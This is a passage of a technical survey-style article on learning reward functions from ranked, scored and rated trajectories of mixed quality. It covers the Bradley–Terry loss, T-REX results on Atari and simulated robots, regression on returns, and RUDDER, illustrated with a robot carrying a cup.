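# Learning Reward Functions from Trajectories of Mixed Quality

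## What is learned, and from what kind of data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Somebody has to supply the reward, and outside games this is often hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, because nobody has a ready formula for good help around the house. Reward learning is the attempt to infer such a formula from data. One source is a set of recorded attempts at a task, some good, some middling and some failed, each labeled with how well it went.

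### States, rewards and returns

For example, a robot arm might have to carry a full cup of water from a counter to a table. The state at each moment consists of the angles of the arm's joints, the tilt of the cup, and the amount of water left in it. The robot chooses an action, here a set of motor commands, and the world moves to a new state. A policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states, and usually actions, in one attempt from start to finish. This setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

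A reward function r attaches a number to each state, or to each state and action together. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it:

R(τ) = r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + …

Here τ is the trajectory, s₀, s₁, … are its states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less unless γ = 1, in which case the return is a plain sum of the rewards.

Suppose the robot's owner wants the cup on the table and the floor dry, and that the true reward, which captures this exactly, is 10 points for delivery and minus 1 point for each second of spilling. In a simulator, the experimenters write down the true reward, hide it from the learner, and use it at the end to score the result. A real owner may have no such formula and simply like some attempts better than others.

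### Two stages

The usual procedure first fits a reward model to the labelled trajectories and then trains a policy on that model. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) calls these steps reward inference and policy optimisation. A reward model is a formula or neural network with adjustable weights that outputs a number for each state. Fitting adds up these numbers along each recorded trajectory and adjusts the weights until the sums agree with the labels. The weights usually then stay fixed while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high return under the model.

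Each label applies to a whole trajectory while the reward applies to individual states, so the fitting has to spread the label over the states along the trajectory. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) explain in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that treating the score as a reward on the last state fails because two very different trajectories, for instance one much longer than the other, can end in the same state with similar scores.

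Learning the reward function separately from the policy has practical advantages. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the reward model can use the standard tools of supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers), that researchers can test it separately from any policy, and that the policy can keep training on unlabelled episodes. A reward function also transfers more easily than a policy. If the owner replaces a robot arm with a heavier one, the old motor commands no longer work, but the penalty for spilling water still applies.

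The split also creates a gap between the recorded states used to fit the reward model and the states the policy may reach during training. In states that no recording includes, the reward model has to extrapolate. Coverage is the extent to which the recordings include the states a later policy will reach. Because of this gap, *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an inferred reward by training a policy on it and scoring that policy by the hidden true reward.

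### Why expert demonstrations are not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, does not need labels. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set it out in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner assumes that the behaviour it observes is optimal and looks for a reward function that would make it so. The main obstacle, which the paper's abstract calls degeneracy, is that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal.

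The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every trajectory then has return zero, so no policy can do better than any other, and the demonstrated way of carrying the cup is optimal. So is throwing the cup at the wall. The all-zero reward therefore "explains" any set of demonstrations whatever. Brown and colleagues observe that a single ranked pair is enough to get rid of it. If a judge places one carry above another, the reward has to give the better one a strictly higher return, and zero is not greater than zero. (In practice the fitting usually goes through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference in returns into a probability of preference. The all-zero reward then predicts a coin toss for every pair, and any reward that puts the better carry ahead fits better.)

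The learner cannot infer much from one pair, though. If the good carry lasted twenty seconds and the bad one ended after eight with the cup on the floor, a reward of 1 per second also ranks them correctly. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a reward model for robot video, cuts both clips of a pair to eight frames so that length cannot serve as a proxy for quality.

Many rewards can fit the same set of demonstrations, and Ng and Russell propose choosing the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This rules out the all-zero reward, but the search still favors rewards that make the demonstrator look near-optimal. Suppose a demonstrator carrying a liquid spills for three seconds at the same corner on every trip. Under the true reward, each trip earns 7 out of a possible 10, so the search will pass over the true reward for one that does not penalize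 spilling at that corner. A policy trained on that reward has no incentive to stop spilling there.

Later methods soften the assumption by treating good actions as more likely than bad ones, but not certain. This handles occasional mistakes well but repeated ones poorly, because a mistake the demonstrator makes every time looks just like a preference. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward function and how that person falls short of it. Brown and colleagues mention a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can still beat its demonstrator if it knows beforehand which features of a state are good and which are bad, although that knowledge is a good part of what one hoped to learn.

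Labels on trajectories provide evidence about the reward that doesn't depend on the demonstrator's skill. If a judge rates a three-second spill below a one-second spill, that is evidence that spilling is bad, whoever was holding the cup. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) describes this as changing the expert's role from demonstrator to judge. The expert must still be competent at scoring, but that requirement is probably easier to meet, since plenty of people can tell a good dive from a bad one without being able to dive.

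### Four kinds of label

Four carries of the cup, with γ = 1, show what the common label types record.

| Attempt | What happened | Numerical return | Rank | Rating (1 to 5) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delivered, nothing spilled | 10 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| B | Delivered, 1 second of spilling | 9 | 2 | 5 | yes |
| C | Delivered, 8 seconds of spilling | 2 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| D | Dropped halfway, 4 seconds of spilling | −4 | 4 | 1 | no |

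Let the reward model have the right form, a points for delivery plus b points per second of spilling, with a and b unknown.

Numerical returns give both the order of the attempts and the differences between them. From attempt A the learner gets a = 10, and from attempt B it gets a + b = 9, so b = −1 and the problem is solved. But a return doesn't include timing, so the learner can't tell from the 9 when the water went over the edge in attempt B. Scores from human judges are also noisy and usually rounded. Burchfiel and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on a small navigation problem, using a simulated judge and thirty randomly generated trajectories. Even with only five possible scores, the learned reward led to policies that achieved on average more than 0.8 of the optimal value.

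A ranking, or a set of pairwise preferences, keeps only the order of the trajectories. Since A beats C and the two differ only in spilling, b must be negative. Since C beats D, a + 8b must exceed 4b, so delivery is worth more than four seconds of spilling. Any ratio above four to one fits the ranking, so the ranking can't identify the true ratio, which is ten to one. It also omits how good the trajectories are overall, so four terrible carries can produce the same ranking as four excellent ones.

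A rating, such as one to five stars, records a trajectory's rough quality but not the differences between trajectories with the same rating. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) treats ratings as ordered bins rather than coarse returns. The bins' boundaries need not be evenly spaced, because the step from two stars to three may cover a much wider range of quality than the step from four to five.

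A success label records only whether an attempt fell above or below a threshold, which constrains the reward very little on these four carries. A reward that gives 5 for delivery and *adds* 1 for each second of spilling produces returns of 5, 6, 13 and 4, and a threshold of 4.5 correctly separates the successes from the failures. A policy trained on that reward would spill water on purpose. A fifth attempt that delivered an empty cup and was labeled a failure could rule this reward out, so the weakness depends on the data as well as the label.

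In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared label types experimentally. On three simulated manipulation tasks, they trained a vision-language model (a network that takes in both images and text) to predict one of three labels from the video of an episode: success or failure, continuous progress between 0 and 1, or progress in five steps. They then used the predictions as reward for further training of a robot policy. Both kinds of progress label did nearly as well as the simulator's own reward, and the learned success label did clearly worse. The simulator's own reward was also a success label, so a binary reward is good enough to train on when it is correct. The difficulty seems to be in learning to predict it. The experiment covered only three tasks with three random seeds each, and these models reward whole episodes rather than single states, but the result fits the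 arithmetic above. Continuous progress did almost no better than five steps, and Lee and colleagues chose the five steps because people can apply them more consistently.

People can't always provide the label that would be best in theory. Progress labels take little effort for an expert video, where Liang and colleagues let them rise in a straight line from the first frame to the last. In a failed attempt where the gripper picks up the cup, loses it and gropes for it again, progress goes up and down, and annotators have no obvious number to write. They can still say that the attempt was worse than a clean delivery, which is why *Robometer* uses comparisons for its failures. Scores, however, can take less effort than comparisons. El Asri and colleagues note that a judge who scores each trajectory once implicitly compares it with all the others, whereas comparing every pair of 100 trajectories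 would take 4,950 comparisons.

### Three kinds of mixture

"Mixed quality" can refer to several properties of a dataset, and they vary independently.

A dataset can contain both high-return and low-return trajectories even when a single performer produced them all. Burchfiel and colleagues generated trajectories with one policy that started at random points and chose actions at random. The returns differed because some trajectories happened to stay on the road while others ended up among the trees.

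A dataset can mix trajectories from different policies, such as a careful human, a half-trained robot and last year's software, without much variety in outcome. Lee and colleagues report that Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, consists mostly of successes, so they had to create failures before they could train a reward model on it.

The data can also be mixed in the tasks attempted. A video of a cup going into the sink is a success if the instruction was to clear the table and a failure if it was to serve the water. Because the label depends on the task, the reward model needs the task as input, usually as a text instruction. Schwarzer and colleagues instead have the network infer the task from several recorded behaviours, which may be arbitrarily poor attempts at it.

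Robometer's training set of over a million trajectories is mixed in all three ways, with expert demonstrations, human videos, simulations and failed robot runs from 21 types of robot. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge software agents, holds one kind of variation fixed by pairing trajectories that attempt the same task with the same tools. The trajectories in the pool it draws from were generated with different language models, instructions and random settings.

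Distinguishing the three is useful because they can be correlated by accident. If humans made all the successful carries and a robot made all the failures, a reward model can predict every label by recognising the human hand, without using any information about the water.

### Overfitting and regularisation

A model overfits when it matches its training labels by relying on accidental patterns in the training sample, and so does worse on new examples. Reward models are prone to this because a network may have a great many weights and only a dozen labelled trajectories to learn from. A regulariser is any change to training meant to discourage overfitting. Burchfiel and colleagues, in a test with about 63,000 features per state, added a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. Brown and colleagues trained five networks on different random pairs and averaged their outputs. Another regulariser,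 dropout, switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. The usual check for overfitting is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on labels kept back from training. This check would not catch the model that looks for the human hand, because the held-out videos show the same hands.

### From scored dialogues to robot video

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Akrour's and Cheng's groups independently introduced learning from preferences in 2011. A method for learning from scored trajectories followed in 2013, and El Asri and colleagues later analysed it and applied it to a spoken dialogue system. In 2016, Shiarlis and colleagues used demonstrations marked as successes or failures. The 2013 and 2016 methods treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features, much as in the cup example with a and b.

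Deep networks extended reward learning to larger problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari video games using human preferences between pairs of trajectories, which required thousands of labels gathered while the policy was training. Two years later, Brown and colleagues showed with T-REX that a small set of ranked trajectories collected beforehand could be enough. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to publications from 2021 and 2022, by which time developers were using preference-based reward models to train language models.

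The terms "state" and "action" also apply to text. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a success mark applies to the finished output. For agents that use software tools, a trajectory also includes the tool calls and their responses. In robotics, the newer reward models work from camera images and a written instruction, without access to joint angles or cup positions, and are meant to cover many tasks and machines with one network. Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models this way as judges of real robot episodes, and none was reliable across all the tasks.

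## How is a reward function fitted to ranked trajectories?

Fitting a reward function to ranked trajectories requires a rule that relates rewards to rankings. Nearly all methods take this rule from a model Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for comparing items in pairs. The model determines the loss that training minimizes, and the loss determines how much each state's reward changes after each comparison.

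### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives every item a hidden strength p, which is a positive number. The probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

P(i ≻ j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

where ≻ means "ranks above". An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers, so the usual practice, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is to write each strength as p = eʳ and let the network output r. For a trajectory τ, r is the return R(τ) that the reward model predicts. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp R(τᵢ) gives

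P(τᵢ ≻ τⱼ) = exp R(τᵢ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ) = σ(d), with d = R(τᵢ) − R(τⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at d = 0. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. (One unit of predicted return works out at about 174 Elo points.)

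Training looks for the reward model under which the observed ranking is most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of the pair probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

L = −Σ log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

The sum runs over all the ranked pairs. Suppose the model predicts a return of 3 for the better trajectory of a pair and 1 for the worse one. Then the difference is d = 2, the preference probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7) = 0.88, and the pair adds −ln 0.88 = 0.13 to the loss.

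### What one comparison does to the rewards

The difference d is the sum of the rewards in the better trajectory minus the sum in the worse one. The derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so the derivative of −log σ(d) is σ(d) − 1, which is −0.12 for this pair. Gradient descent moves each number against its derivative, so it raises every reward in the better trajectory and lowers every reward in the worse one by the same amount, proportional to 0.12. If the model ranked the pair wrongly, with d = −2, the factor would be 0.88 and the correction about seven times as large. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect.

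A network can't move the reward of one state on its own, because all the states share the same weights θ. The gradient with respect to the weights is

∇L = (σ(d) − 1) · ∇[R(better) − R(worse)]

and whatever the two trajectories have in common cancels in the square brackets. In the cup example, attempts A and C differ only by eight seconds of spilling, so comparing them leaves a, the reward for delivery, alone and pushes b, the reward per second of spilling, down by eight times the factor 1 − σ(d).

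The loss also doesn't fully determine the reward function. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that preferences identify rewards only through differences in return. Adding the same amount to every trajectory's return therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and it is harmless because it favours no policy over another. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can be harmful. The constant cancels when the two compared stretches have the same length, so it doesn't affect the loss, but in a task that can end early, a positive constant rewards the robot for taking longer to finish.

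The rankings also don't determine the scale of the rewards. Once a model ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling every reward lowers the loss further, and the final scale depends on when training stops and how noisy the labels are. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalize the learned rewards to zero mean and a fixed standard deviation before training a policy on them.

### T-REX, step by step

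T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) uses the loss above. Newer methods have replaced several of its parts, but it is still the usual baseline.

The method starts from a set of trajectories ranked from worst to best. In most experiments, Brown and colleagues took these from a reinforcement learning agent saved at intervals during its training. They sorted the trajectories by true return, then trained the reward model using the order but not the returns themselves. The trajectories contain observations but no actions.

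Each Atari game had twelve trajectories, which make only 66 pairs. To get more training examples, T-REX takes a random segment from each of two ranked trajectories and labels the one from the better trajectory as better. Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments for simulated robots, and 6,000 pairs of segments 50 to 100 observations long for the Atari games. In the racing game Enduro, short segments led to a policy that scored no points, so they instead used 2,000 pairs of whole trajectories, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

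In the other Atari games, the segment from the better trajectory must start no earlier than the segment from the worse one. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the opening of a good one, and Brown and colleagues found that it worked better than unrestricted sampling. They add that it encourages rewards that increase as the game progresses. This second effect comes from the sampling rule rather than the ranking. Even if the two trajectories were equally good, the rule would teach the model that later frames are better, an assumption that suits games in which progress accumulates.

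The reward network for Atari takes four consecutive frames as input. The score and the number of lives are blacked out because the network could otherwise learn to base its output on the displayed score.

Before policy training, the outputs need a common scale. For the robots, Brown and colleagues divide the output of each network in their ensemble of five by its standard deviation before averaging, and they add the simulator's standard penalty for large joint forces. A policy trained on the penalty alone doesn't walk forward. For Atari, they pass the output through a logistic function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This also gives every frame a positive reward, so longer games receive more total reward. They then train the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using 50 million frames for Atari.

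### Why inherited labels are noisy

A bad attempt usually has good stretches. Suppose attempt C lasted 20 seconds and water spilled over the edge between seconds 8 and 16. A quarter of its possible four-second segments contain no spilling and look just like segments of the flawless attempt A, but they still inherit attempt C's label of "worse".

Much of this noise averages out over thousands of pairs. Clean carrying appears in segments of A, where the loss pushes its reward up, and in segments of C, where the loss pushes it down. Spilling appears only in C, so the loss only pushes its reward down. The fitted reward therefore comes to favor behavior that occurs more often in better trajectories than in worse ones.

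The reward model can learn features that have no bearing on quality, like the human hand in the earlier example. When segments inherit their labels from whole trajectories, the model partly learns to identify which trajectory a segment came from, and it can tell twelve trajectories apart in many ways.

### Results on games and robots

The next table gives the true scores on eight Atari games. The last two columns are from a test with crowd workers' rankings, discussed below.

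| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd labels | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

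With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and scored more than twice as high in four of them. Two imitation methods that Brown and colleagues ran for comparison mostly scored below the average demonstration. The scores appear to come from the best of three training runs, which inflates them somewhat, but that would not explain a rise as large as the one in Breakout, from 32 to 221.

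The results for individual games are less clear than the overall count. In Pong, the reward model overfitted and gave higher reward to long games without a clear winner, though the always-positive reward per frame may have contributed. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true return poorly, but the policy still scored forty times the best demonstration because it found a repeatable trick, absent from all the demonstrations, for luring an enemy off the edge of the board. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is right.

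When Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on recordings of novice human players, it did poorly on maze games with several objectives. It scored 0 on Hero, 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human scored 2,600, and 551 on Ms Pacman, where the best human scored 1,360. It scored well above the best human recording on Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball.

Brown and colleagues varied the quality of the demonstrations for the simulated robots. Stage 1 contains only the earliest and worst trajectories, and later stages add better ones. The numbers are distances travelled.

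| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranking by training time | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
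| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

The one-legged Hopper gave the most impressive result. The best of its nine trajectories covered 3.7, while the policy trained on the learned reward covered 15.1, close to the most PPO achieves with the true reward. Extrapolation was more limited on HalfCheetah, where the stage 1 demonstrations crawl and the trained policy only crawls faster. On the four-legged Ant, 40 stage 2 trajectories led to a policy far worse than the best of them. Brown and colleagues attribute this to a weaker correlation between learned and true returns, but that mostly describes the failure rather than explaining it.

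### How many wrong labels can the method take?

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of ranking errors by swapping randomly chosen neighbours in the ranking of the nine stage 1 Hopper trajectories. Performance held up reasonably well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order, or about five of the 36 pairs.

For a more realistic test, Brown and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. They collected six votes per pair, used the majority as the label, and discarded pairs with a tie or a "not sure" majority. They put label accuracy at 63% to 88%, although their detailed results include Enduro at 58.6%. T-REX trained on these labels still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Its score on Enduro collapsed, and its score on Pong fell well below the best demonstration. But its score on Beam Rider did not drop, even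 though the labels there were hardly better than Enduro's, so the share of wrong labels can't fully explain the poor results.

By contrast, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two other preference-based methods with simulated teachers on walking and manipulation tasks, and found that they often performed poorly when the teacher flipped 10% of the labels. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because swapping neighbours in a ranking mostly confuses trajectories of nearly equal quality, whereas the *B-Pref* teacher flips obvious comparisons as often as close ones. Flipping the obvious ones does the most damage under the Bradley–Terry loss, because the factor that scales a label's gradient is nearly 1 when the label contradicts the model by a wide margin.

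Christiano and colleagues partly remedy this by assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the preference probability to 0.05 + 0.9σ(d). When a label contradicts a model that is only mildly confident (d = −2), the factor drops from 0.88 to 0.60. At d = −6, it drops from nearly 1 to about 0.04, so the label is treated as a likely mistake and has little effect on training.

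Judges can also deviate from the model without making mistakes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three items. Suppose judges prefer A to B and A to C 52.5% of the time each, and B to C 62% of the time. No single scale reproduces all three percentages. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts C at 0, A at about 0.27 and B at about 0.33. It ranks B above A, although A wins their direct comparison, because B's larger win over C outweighs that narrow loss. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't change the ranking.

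Trajectories can also be ranked without a judge. Brown and colleagues ranked them by training time, assuming that whatever the learning agent did later was better. The results were close to those with the true ranking on most stages, but around 30% lower on Hopper stages 1 and 3. A related method, D-REX, ranks trajectories by how much random noise was added to the policy that produced them. Both methods depend on an assumption about what makes a trajectory better, and the first assumption fails if the learner gets worse for a while.

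### Do many comparisons prevent overfitting by themselves?

Brown and colleagues suggest that T-REX extrapolates well "likely due to the powerful regularizing effect" of many pairwise constraints. This is plausible because every comparison rules out some reward functions, including the all-zero one.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) make the mathematical case for learning a reward function from rankings in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison between trajectories rules out the possible weights on one side of a plane. A randomly placed plane halves the remaining space of weights, so seven such comparisons leave less than 1% of it. Brown, Goo and Niekum acknowledge that nobody can place the planes randomly in practice.

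The constraints that a ranking places on the reward function overlap. If the first trajectory beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must beat the third, so comparing those two adds no new constraint. A ranking of twelve trajectories contains 66 pairs, but only the 11 between neighbours are independent. Training on thousands of segment pairs exposes the network to more varied states, but the labels all come from those 11 comparisons. The trajectories also came from one agent at successive points in its training, so many of the constraints probably rule out similar reward functions.

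Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct a case in which correct comparisons lead to a wrong reward. There are three actions, and only action 1 has any true value. One demonstrator always takes action 1, two take action 1 about 5% of the time and action 2 otherwise, and a fourth always takes action 3. Each of the first three is correctly ranked above the fourth. The learner must divide a fixed total of reward among the three actions, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives all of it to action 2. This fits two comparisons well and gives the third a probability of one half, so the loss is lower than if action 1 received all the reward, which would fit only one comparison well. A policy trained on the fitted reward earns no true reward.

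The example depends on two missing comparisons, those between action 1 and each of the two mixed demonstrators. T-REX draws its pairs from the whole ranking, and adding these two makes the fit assign all the reward to action 1 again. The objection is therefore strongest for partial comparisons, such as a crowd would supply, where some contrasts appear many times and others never. The fit seems to depend on whether the pairs contrast the right things, which the number of pairs does not reliably indicate.

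A newer experiment had a similar result. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) combined the T-REX reward with offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data without any new trial and error. They used twelve standard datasets of simulated robots and ranked all, half, a tenth or a twentieth of the trajectories, again using the true return as a stand-in for a human. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, the scores summed over the datasets were 960, 987, 971 and 963 respectively, compared with 992 for training on the true reward. For Hopper, a twentieth meant about ten trajectories. Ranking twenty times as many trajectories did not measurably improve the total score, and on one HalfCheetah dataset the score fell steadily from 55 to 43 as the ranked share grew. Sestini and colleagues do not explain this decline.

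This helps anyone who has to rank by hand, but it counts against the regularisation claim. However, offline training keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which can hide a poor reward. On the expert Hopper data, replacing every reward with the same constant gave a score of 95, compared with 110 for the true reward. In the 3D video game that Sestini and colleagues also tested, the scores were 33.1 with the constant, 34.5 with the learned reward and 34.4 with the true reward, which are too close to provide much evidence about the reward model.

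### What has changed since 2019

The loss is the part of the method that has changed least. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most methods still use the Bradley–Terry model, and *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses T-REX rather than the later D-REX as its baseline because D-REX only changes where the rankings come from. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies the method well outside robotics and games, learning rewards from the logs of business software agents. It discards the numerical scores and keeps only the order.

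Researchers have worked more on where the comparisons come from. Liang and colleagues create extra pairs for robot video by playing part of an expert recording backwards, so that a cup, for example, returns to the counter, and labelling the result as worse than the original. They also pair videos of one task with videos of another. The label on a rewound clip refers to something visible in the clip, unlike an inherited segment label.

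*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) keeps the usual loss on pairs and adds the user's stated reason for each choice. The reason is evidence of which differences between the two segments mattered. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) asks for preferences between imagined trajectories instead of recorded ones. In its experiments, this approach needed substantially fewer labels than a standard method trained on pairs of real trajectories.

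Some recent work alters the loss, including *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which examines the second factor in the gradient, ∇[R(better) − R(worse)], for reward models that judge text. The size of this factor grows with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two items. Two answers that differ by one fatal error in a line of code have nearly the same representations, so the pair produces a weak correction even when the model ranks it the wrong way round, while a pair that differs in everything produces a strong one. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with the same prediction error and confirmed that the gradient still grew with distance within each group.

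Their remedy divides each pair's loss by the pair's distance relative to a running average. It improved accuracy by more than 5% on the reasoning part of a standard benchmark, where near-identical pairs are common. Whether it would also help with robot trajectories is an open question, but a good carry and a carry with one small spill are also nearly identical.

Other losses do not use the logistic function. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) trains the reward towards 0 for the worse behaviour and towards a chosen value k for the better one, which fixes the scale that Bradley–Terry leaves undetermined. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses a squared-error loss on rankings derived from rating classes.

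Kim and colleagues keep a set of reward functions instead of choosing a single best fit. Someone sets an upper bound on how far each demonstrator is from optimal, and the method keeps every reward function consistent with all the bounds. More data can only shrink this set, and a frequent comparison can't override a rare one. But the bounds carry more information than a ranking. In the three-action example, they specify from the start that the first demonstrator is optimal, which is most of the answer.

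*PROF* (2025) replaces the neural network with program code. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and the method scores each one by how often it gives expert trajectories a higher return than other recorded or deliberately disturbed trajectories. The comparisons select among finished functions instead of adjusting thousands of weights, which leaves much less room for overfitting.

Two criticisms of T-REX remain after these changes. *SPLASH!* (2025) points to its failures on long games such as Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, and to the hours of manual ranking that preference-based methods often need, though the ten Hopper trajectories in *TROFI* suggest that ranking can take little effort. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects to freezing the reward model before policy training, because that leaves the coverage gap open. Christiano and colleagues avoided this in 2017 by collecting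 new comparisons while the policy trained, but a human had to remain available to make them.

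## How is a reward function fitted to returns and ratings?

With numerical returns, the fitting can be more direct than with rankings. Every recorded trajectory supplies one equation: the model's rewards along it should add up to the observed return. Training minimises the squared error in these equations,

L = mean over trajectories of [G(τ) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)]²

where G(τ) is the observed return, r is the reward model, and γ = 1. Suppose the model predicts 6 for a trajectory with an observed return of 9. Gradient descent then pushes up the reward of every step in it by the same amount, in proportion to the error of 3, even for steps where water was going over the edge. As with rankings, only the contrasts between trajectories separate good steps from bad ones.

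### One equation per trajectory

When the number of states is small, a reward function can be fitted to returns by ordinary linear regression, as *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) shows. The regression estimates the reward of each state-action pair from each trajectory's return and the number of times each pair occurred in it. Because these counts are observed, the regression doesn't require a model of how the environment responds to actions.

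In the cup example, the unknowns are the rewards for a second without spilling, a second with spilling, and a delivery. Suppose the three successful carries took 20 seconds each and attempt D ended after 10 seconds.

| Attempt | Dry seconds | Spilling seconds | Deliveries | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 19 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 12 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

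The true reward (0, −1 and 10) fits all four rows. But a reward of 0.5 per dry second, −0.5 per spilling second and nothing for delivery also fits the first three rows exactly. A policy trained on that reward would carry the cup around for as long as possible. The first three rows can't distinguish the value of time from the value of delivering, because each has 20 seconds and one delivery. Attempt D rules out the wrong reward, which predicts a return of 1 for it when the label is −4.

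Real problems have far more unknowns. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) work with simulated robots whose trajectories run to 1,000 steps, with one label per trajectory. They call the problem ill-posed because some solutions fit the returns but give a policy little guidance.

### Scored trajectories

Burchfiel et al. and El Asri et al. reduce the number of unknowns by describing each state with features φ₁, φ₂, … and giving each feature a single weight. The reward is r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …, so a trajectory's return is the sum of its discounted feature totals, weighted in the same way. They compute these totals for each trajectory, regress the judge's scores on them, and use the fitted weights to define the reward for training a policy. All states that share a feature share its weight, so a few scored trajectories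 also provide evidence about the rewards of states that none of them visited.

However, someone has to choose the right features beforehand. If there are tens of thousands of features, no realistic number of scores supplies enough equations to determine the weights, so Burchfiel and colleagues add a penalty on the weights.

Regression on scores also assumes that a score behaves like a sum of rewards over time. Ren and colleagues give examples where this is reasonable, such as the distance a robot runs, the time a trip takes, or the number of products made in an hour. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for a judge's mark out of ten. A judge might take off three points for the first spill and hardly anything for the second, and a fixed reward for each second of spilling can't reproduce that.

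### Rewarding changes in the predicted return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, get per-step rewards from a network that predicts the final return while the trajectory is still unfolding. The network is an LSTM, a type that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it. It trains on completed trajectories and has to predict the total return at every step. The reward for a step is then the change in the prediction:

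rₜ = g(first t steps) − g(first t − 1 steps)

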